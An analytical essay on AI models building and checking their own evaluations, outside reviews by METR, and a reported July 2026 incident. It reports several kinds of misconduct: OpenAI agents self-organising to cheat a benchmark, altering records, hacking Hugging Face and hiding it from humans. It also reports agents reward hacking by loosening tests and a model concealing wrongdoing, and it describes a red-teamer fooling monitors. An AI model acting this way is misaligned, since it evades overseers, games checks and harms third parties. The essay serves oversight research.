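In the first part of his review, Mowshowitz overstates the case when he writes that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Independent organisations ran several of the tests in the card, including ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles) and two tests of professional work, and biology experts took part in others. His description fits the alignment assessment better, and Anthropic's second reason depends on that assessment.

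Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, singled out the use of Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software. He credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for outside evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, compared the arrangement to a company marking its own homework. He didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, and warned against punishing the company that discloses the most. Mowshowitz also thought the release was the right decision, but he worried that the same procedures wouldn't reveal a problem if the next model had one.

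All three were also uneasy about how Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, a threshold set in its policy. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had planned to use for ruling this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

At first, 11 of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to replace such a researcher even with three months of improvements to its tools, three thought it was likely to, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted the five who thought replacement was likely or already possible, because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view. Each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so in the final count none of the 16 thought replacement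 was likely or already possible.

If a company rechecks only the answers that point to danger, it can correct errors in only one direction. The five may well have misread the question, but some of the 11 might also have changed their minds if somebody had asked them. The wording of the question also made a reassuring result more likely. According to Mowshowitz, it asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have counted as a no. The survey was a weak human check on automated tests that had stopped being informative.

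OpenAI made a similar disclosure in the same month, crediting its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with helping to develop itself, including by diagnosing test results. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI "did the same" as Anthropic. The jobs overlap but differ somewhat, because a person can check a diagnosis against the logs before acting on it, while a change to the evaluation software alters the logged results themselves. The difference is smaller if engineers act on the model's diagnoses without checking them.

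### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage research, software or decisions in ways that later led to catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was less convinced by some of the reasoning. The review doesn't discuss the debugging passage, though two of the four general claims it assesses are the two reasons Anthropic gave in that passage.

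| Anthropic's claim | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Models trained under current practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals | Agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agrees, but finds significant problems in the analysis |

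The third claim matters most for the debugging problem. Finding no evidence is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden any, and METR didn't think Anthropic had ruled that out. METR expected models to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios and noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had done much of the grading in some of them.

While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and different cheating checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR treats this cheating as only weak evidence of a secret long-term goal. But an agent can damage an evaluation without such a goal, through ordinary reward hacking. For example, an agent repairing a verifier might make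 a failing test pass by loosening the rule.

The review also mentions a faulty result in the card. Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. It later told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The episode shows that a developer can have doubts about a published score that most readers of the card won't hear about, though nothing connects the fault to the model's own debugging.

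METR based its conclusion partly on evidence from outside the tests, and would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company doesn't have that kind of evidence when it decides whether to release a model, or when it decides, earlier, whether to let staff use it.

The review was not fully independent either. Anthropic could veto its publication, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. METR says the change didn't affect its main conclusions. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for such assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them.

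### What later system cards disclose

In February, Anthropic gave the debugging practice its own heading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, has no such heading in its table of contents. The missing heading doesn't show whether the practice grew, because the company may have restricted it, discussed it elsewhere or come to regard it as too ordinary to mention.

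According to the April card, Anthropic was worried enough about the model's likely abilities to hold a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, a precaution it had never taken before. Staff began using an early version on February 24, six weeks before the card came out. A model can do a great deal of engineering in that time, including on evaluation software. The card also gives examples of the model concealing wrongdoing, including a case where it covered up its access to the correct answer. This behavior is a particular problem in an agent that repairs tests, because it will often need to see the correct answers.

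Anthropic also concluded that Mythos Preview was not speeding up its research enough to cross the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about a later model, makes a related criticism. It argues that some of the card's reassurances go further than its evidence, partly because the judges in the alignment assessment were models very similar to the one they assessed. The essay doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, and its objection to the card's inference would hold even if the model behaved perfectly.

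By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to "low rather than very low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. That uncertainty weakens the first of its two reasons from February, a general expectation about models trained in its usual way. The change is small, but incidents prompted it, while the February assessment had relied heavily on tests.

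Models were also writing much more of the company's code by then. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026. The article links this to Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process makes the slowest remaining part matter more. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If a model cuts the writing to half an hour, the job takes two and a half hours instead of ten, and review accounts for 80% of it. Anyone who wants to go faster will then look for ways to shorten the review. Anthropic had already warned in February that teams might accept changes they didn't understand.

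### What four companies showed METR

A company's account of its own work is more credible if an outsider has seen the underlying information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to meeting that condition than earlier reviews did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied private information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

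METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very robust.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. Evaluation software is only partly easy to verify. It is easy to check that a test runs and returns a score, but hard to check that the score means anything, as the keyword counts and the nine-task benchmark in the earlier experiments showed.

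Neither METR's executive summary nor its progress report separates work on evaluation software from other engineering, or gives the share of such work that people review. The nearest figure is in METR's earlier review of Anthropic, where METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%. Those percentages refer to monitoring for misbehavior rather than code review, so people may have checked far more than 10% of the code itself.

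Partial monitoring is much better at finding repeated misbehaviour than single incidents. Suppose a company monitors a random 10% of sessions and recognises every bad one it sees. If an agent does something wrong in 20 separate sessions, the company has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent makes a bad change to a verifier in just one session, the chance is only 10%, even though that change can affect every later result.

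METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model and trying to defeat the company's monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that the monitors would be very difficult for current models to beat, because these models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems. That inference holds only as long as the company reads the reasoning and the reasoning is honest.

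The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on the earlier review, over which Anthropic had a veto, but they still had considerable influence over it. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without METR saying so, so readers can't know whether any company dropped out besides the four that stayed. The companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR flagged removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. If one company reviewed its agents' work much less carefully than the others, this process might not have revealed it.

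### Measuring automated research with the models that do it

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to work that Claude carries out under human supervision, which the company labels AL4. The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much of the evaluation work Claude leads.

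Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. The index is therefore itself a case of an AI system grading the work of AI systems to measure how much they can do without people.

A modest error rate could change the figure noticeably. Suppose Claude led 20% of the work, and the rating model recognised 90% of those cases but also wrongly counted 10% of the rest. It would report 18% plus 8%, or 26%. But a constant error rate can't explain the whole rise. A rater that wrongly counted 10% of the other work would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing, and Anthropic reported under 1%. Errors could have produced the rise only if they grew over the six months, which could happen if Claude's descriptions of its own work became more confident or the company switched to a more generous rating model. Otherwise, a large part of the increase is probably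 real.

People could test this by rating a random sample of the work themselves, without seeing the model's verdicts. They would still have to agree on what counts as leading. If a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs the experiment, and the researcher rejects the first result and asks for another, reasonable people could disagree about who led.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

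The name suggests more independence than the reported results support. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Because this share excludes failed tasks, a hypothetical success rate of 80% would mean that agents completed fewer than 40% of all such tasks without help. These tasks were also shorter than the several days in OpenAI's definition, and an agent has more chances to go wrong on longer tasks.

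An intervention can be anything from a one-line clarification to the rescue of a failed experiment, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much people contributed. OpenAI's figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because it covers tasks its agents had already completed successfully, while Anthropic's covers all of the company's research and development. Both figures could improve greatly while people still chose every research question and decided what counted as a good answer.

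## The July 2026 case in which agents organised themselves

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a decision system that nobody had requested, unlike the agents in the experiments and company reports above, which built evaluations because somebody had asked them to. The system had a coordinator, assignments, vetoes and deadlines. The agents used it to try to cheat on a test and to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

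OpenAI published its own account on August 26. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### A test that many agents couldn't pass

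Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a given program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. It had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

Many of the tasks had no solution, which the benchmark's makers hadn't intended. They estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so the organising came mostly from agents that were stuck.

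The agents got round their isolation and altered some records.

### From a request for help to a coordinator

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted to an improvised message board asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

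Agents invented the board's customs as they went along. One created a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own because the main list had grown too long, and others copied the idea. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers verify the sender. At least 19 agents adopted this practice within the day, though at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

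The agent that started the board had little computing budget left. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent, which now had the notes and the time, became the main coordinator, and other agents took the work it handed out.

The coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take on risky experiments.

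The resulting organisation was looser than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Other agents sent the remaining 90% of assignments, and still others led the attack on Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, only 25 seemed to be following an assignment or an agreed division of labour. Many agents read the board and picked a job.

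Hasan and colleagues give only the most autonomous agents on their scale the authority to rearrange a team. Nobody had granted these agents that authority. An agent that received an assignment could trace it to another agent, but not to a person.

### How the group decided

In several cases that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent announced what it planned to do, waited for objections and treated silence as consent. Agents regulated this with a few keywords, using HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, STOP to call off an activity, and "owner" to mark the agent responsible for a shared file or project.

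The agents' self-organisation sometimes worked well. One team had agreed that only one agent could write to a shared store. Then a file disappeared from the store, and its owner stopped answering. A teammate with a copy considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It found an earlier case in which an agent had waited for a set time before stepping in, so it announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and held off making further changes.

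A veto also stopped one agent from contacting a real person. The agent had gained access to an email account and asked the board whether it could write to a researcher to request a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first obeyed. The agent that cast the veto appears to be the one that made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face, which suggests that it objected to deceiving a person even though it was willing to break into a company.

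The rules were much less useful when agents were in a hurry. One agent proposed a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. An agent that checked the board every five minutes would have had about a 13% chance of seeing that proposal in time. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, after which a different agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

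Nobody could enforce a HOLD either. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. A second agent found that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, and suspected a "reckless or malign" colleague.

The group was better at correcting some of its factual mistakes. Agents were trying to find out why their computing environments occasionally restarted, and one predicted a restart from very little data and told a whole team to prepare for it. When the restart didn't come, other agents quickly pointed this out. When a volunteer in a related experiment went silent, the others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

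### Why agents gave up their own chances

Several of the group's projects needed an agent to risk failing its own task. A volunteer might try something that could crash its run, or collect information that would reach the others only after it had stopped.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had seen the answer to their task illegitimately and called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent that still had a very large budget worried about forfeiting its chance, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

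Recruiters used the same argument to pressure agents. One agent had promised to run an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told the first that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have run the experiment.

An agent that values the others' success as much as its own should give up one percentage point of its chance of passing if it expects the experiment to raise the others' chances by more than one percentage point in total. It is harder to explain why the agents valued each other's success at all, since the task didn't tell them to help each other, as one of them noted.

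OpenAI believes the behavior came from training some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, a habit that then spread to agents meant to work alone. Its technical report adds that the main model had trained during a period when agents were already using an earlier message board. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may also have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train a similar model without the collaborative training and see whether it still contacted other agents.

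The agents were willing to help only up to a point. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting it. It estimated the risk to its task at more than 10% and thought there was little left to learn.

### A shared mistake about the scoring

Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to work out the hidden answer to any task. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer alone.

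The "poisoned" agents therefore had a good chance of passing, and some of them gave up that chance for no benefit. The same mistake led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, and 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour showed an interest in this. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

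Having more than a thousand agents did little to guard against this error, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and newcomers could read the mistaken belief on the board as soon as they arrived. As with the retailer's checkers, a copy that makes the same errors adds no protection. The agents also had little chance to learn from experience, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run. They coordinated well enough to correct a bad prediction about restarts, where they could see the evidence, but not to correct the false belief about the scorer.

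### Aware of the rules, and silent

The transcripts contradict the suggestion in early coverage that the agents saw nothing wrong with what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may well be right.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task, and found none that concluded the attack was part of it. One agent that acknowledged this reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part, and one decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack.

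The investigators found no agent that told a human what was happening. A search of about 1,300 transcripts turned up three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it, and none of them looked for a way. Others took their concerns to the board, which they treated as an authority.

Some people at OpenAI had already seen signs of this behavior. OpenAI reports that on June 27 an alert led staff to an earlier message board, which agents had built during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The company erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the service the agents had used, but agents had a new board by the evening after testing resumed.

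Early on July 12, a large share of the agents in the July group stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, a week before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

### How firm the findings are

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and obtained a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that sent them. The fuller record mattered because their second draft had relied on transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they didn't learn until the third visit that agents had altered some records. They found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't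 rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI still had a lot of control over the result. It set the scope and could redact any information that wasn't public. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, which is why many of the published quotations are paraphrases. The investigators say the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. On METR's usual terms, they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

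Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly all the data came from that week. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or what agents did inside OpenAI's network between July 13 and 19.

Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents overlooked data and invented differences between datasets, and one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved, and the investigators worry that it described the motives of the agents in the incident too charitably and made their coordination look more impressive than it was. AI systems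 picked out and summarised many of the anecdotes, so the stories about vetoes and teamwork are less reliable than the raw counts.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files | Counted them in a copy of the board | Firm, within a few thousand |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | A model labelled the transcripts | Fairly firm, though some agents took part only briefly |
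| One coordinator sent about 10% of assignments | Combined two different ways of identifying assignments | Rough |
| Most agents wanted information about the scorer | A model labelled the motives of 100 agents, with little human checking | Plausible, but the percentages are weak |
| No agent told a human | A model searched all the transcripts | Strong evidence that it was at least very rare |

The main model, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, may have been unusually prone to this kind of organising. OpenAI labelled it "highly persistent". About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so the behaviour isn't unique to the research model. But people outside OpenAI can't tell which model was more prone to it without knowing how many agents the company launched on each.

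It is also unclear how much the organisation helped. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent could not have done alone, such as experiments that needed one agent to volunteer to fail, but they acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. In the period the researchers studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

### How alarming was it?

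Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes well beyond the joint report in her personal interpretation. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. She wrote after the investigation that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which would begin with control of an AI company. She thinks that within about six months, the most capable agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside such a company. She fears that a later group could put as much effort into fooling people as the July agents put into trying to fool a scorer.

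Nobody has defined a scale on which this case would be halfway, and her forecast assumes that agents will acquire an aim that these agents didn't show. They were trying to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. Her point about the trend is stronger, because six months earlier the typical public case involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, published in July before the investigations came out, reported a more sceptical view from Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria. He argued that talk of a model "going rogue" is good storytelling that moves the blame from the company to the model. The later evidence supports him on blame. OpenAI gave persistent agents unsolvable tasks and large budgets, and resumed testing after its staff had come across an earlier board. But the self-organisation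 was real, since outside investigators read the messages.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some training runs after it. The company blames reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report includes almost none of the agents' own reasoning. The second objection applies more to the technical report than to OpenAI's accompanying post, which quotes several agents. OpenAI's explanation may be right about each agent individually, but it is less reassuring about the group, because agents that adopt one another's goals can carry an ordinary attempt to cheat much further than any of them would alone.

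### Other message boards

OpenAI widened its review in September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still describes the July attack as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

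By September 25, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about unexpected or potentially harmful activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. In some cases, models had used public wiki pages as shared message boards. OpenAI researchers had told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the July incident had tended to improvise such boards since at least May. The investigators also mention reports of similar boards in incidents at other companies.

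Agents have therefore left notes for one another outside that one week in July. But the later findings are much weaker evidence that agents often form groups with a coordinator, recruiters and vetoes, because a shared wiki page is far simpler.

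## What human overseers can still check

Human monitoring did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff received an alert about an agent-built message board two weeks earlier and let the test continue. Human checks on AI-built evaluations can fail when there is more work than people can read, when reviewers approve work they don't understand, or when the checker shares the builder's interests or errors.

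### More code than people can read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Outsiders can't see how closely people review that code, so *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studies public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub instead. It compares early 2024, when its methods found no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. The projects, from 224 organisations, accepted 54,000 to 162,000 proposed changes per quarter.

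By the end of that period, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk through automation, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half in 2024 to less than 30% later, though the fall was smaller in projects that stayed active throughout.

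An increase of 183% means 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before, comments per line would fall to 35% of the old level, close to what the study found. The match is rough, because one figure describes the typical contributor and the other combines all changes. Still, it suggests that reviewers are putting in about as much effort as in 2024, spread over nearly three times as much code. Some of the extra code may be routine and need no comment. The study also didn't measure how many errors got through, and volunteers on GitHub may review differently from paid staff at an AI company.

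The companies themselves show signs of the same pressure. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July that Anthropic was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and people look only at exceptions.

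### Measurements that would show a handover

If people can't read everything, a company can still measure where AI systems have taken over and direct its reviewers there. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for this. Some track automation in general, through measures such as the number of researchers or the share of spending on computing. Five would be particularly useful for showing that an AI system was taking over evaluation or decisions.

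| Metric | Possible sign of a handover | Can companies collect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| List of what agents may do, and with whose approval | Agents may edit verifiers or start training runs without review | Yes, since companies already set these permissions |
| Survey of AI use in high-stakes decisions | People adopt more of the AI's recommendations without significant changes | Yes, once they agree which decisions count |
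| How researchers spend their time | Time spent reviewing AI output stays flat while output grows | Partly, since it needs tracking software and raises privacy concerns |
| Defects in AI-generated work, grouped by how people reviewed it | Defects rise in work that people barely reviewed | Only with difficulty, since people disagree about what counts as a defect in research |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | More cases of manipulated results or hidden misbehaviour | Partly, since few companies have the monitoring |

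Chan and colleagues recommend the survey of high-stakes decisions as one of the easiest places to start, yet they rate its feasibility only "low to moderate" in their detailed entry. Asking the questions is easy, but a company first has to decide which decisions matter enough to track. It could add the questions to the form that managers already sign before a large training run. Managers would then report whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged.

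The permission list is the best of the five to start with, because it would show a handover on the day it happened. At the retailer, the list might let version B add refund tasks freely, require an engineer's approval for changes to the verifier, and bar B from changing the release threshold. If next month's list no longer requires that approval, anyone who compares the two lists can see the difference. But the list shows only the formal rule. An engineer who approves every change within ten seconds still complies with it, so the company also needs the figures on review time and defects.

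Most of these metrics show a change only after it has happened. The company also collects them itself, and Chan and colleagues note that it might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A fall in detected subversion attempts could mean that the models are making fewer attempts or hiding them better. The totals can also miss the most important step, because if agents already do everything except choose the research direction, giving them that job would barely change the figures.

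Bodkin and colleagues add that none of these numbers determines when a company should stop. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some similar figures, such as how often people intervene in agents' work, but neither has named a level that would trigger limits.

### Approving what nobody understands

Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work Claude "leads" covers tasks in which a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. A manager who approved the keyword-counting evaluation of the careers adviser would have done so without understanding it.

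In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't save much time. The result applies most directly to people learning something new. An engineer who has worked on a system for ten years may keep her understanding for a while, but every large change an agent makes leaves part of the system new to her too.

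Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts question a company's staff about work the staff have accepted. The auditors would spend months inside the company, with access to its code and records. They would choose a "contribution", a meaningful piece of research such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. One contribution may contain the work of hundreds of agents. The people who directed the work and accepted its results answer for it, however little of it they did themselves.

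The auditors read the code, results and decision records and draw up questions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting resembles an oral exam and might last 90 minutes. Staff may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after approving the work.

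The questions cover five topics. Staff must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, but they need only good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. Different people can answer different questions, as long as at least one person in the room can answer adequately on each important aspect.

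The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap is enough to fail. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use, until the auditors have verified that somebody understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. To discourage scapegoating, the company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

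The scheme audits a random sample of contributions. If 25% of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to reach a 90% chance. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that a company is losing control in general, but a poor way to find one dangerous change. If a company completes 1,000 contributions per quarter and audits 22 of them at random, any given contribution has about a 2% chance of being audited.

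No company has tried these audits of whether staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take two auditors about 1,000 hours in total and company staff about 150 hours. They admit that if the pilot found few problems, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect gaps in their understanding. Their two worked examples are fictional, and a Claude model drafted them.

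If the audit were applied to AI-built evaluations, it would probably have caught the problem with the careers adviser, because staff pass on software behavior only if they can say what they specified and what the agent delivered, and the manager couldn't. It would have been less useful for the nine tasks that decided DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ranking in EvalBuilder. A team could explain that design fully and pass, because under the rubric, errors of scientific judgment about findings and results lead to recommendations and don't count as failures to understand.

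### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Comprehension audits need auditors who are independent enough to fail the company they are auditing. Third-party evaluators come closest today. There are a few dozen such organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Outside evaluators often work in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release, reduced the scope of its assessment, and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

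Evaluators' access also depends on the developer. METR labels each of its published assessments by whether the company took part. Only three of the 22 are labeled "No company involvement", and all three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An outsider can test a public model without permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to test it before release or to see its unedited reasoning.

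Many evaluators have contracts with the companies they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators had said to her they must be careful because they want companies to "let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Jefferson Public Radio). Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggested that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

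With a common fund, evaluators would no longer depend on companies for fees, but they would still need them for access. METR takes no payment, yet it said in one report that its need for unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Personal ties are a further complication. METR shares a building with some AI company staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

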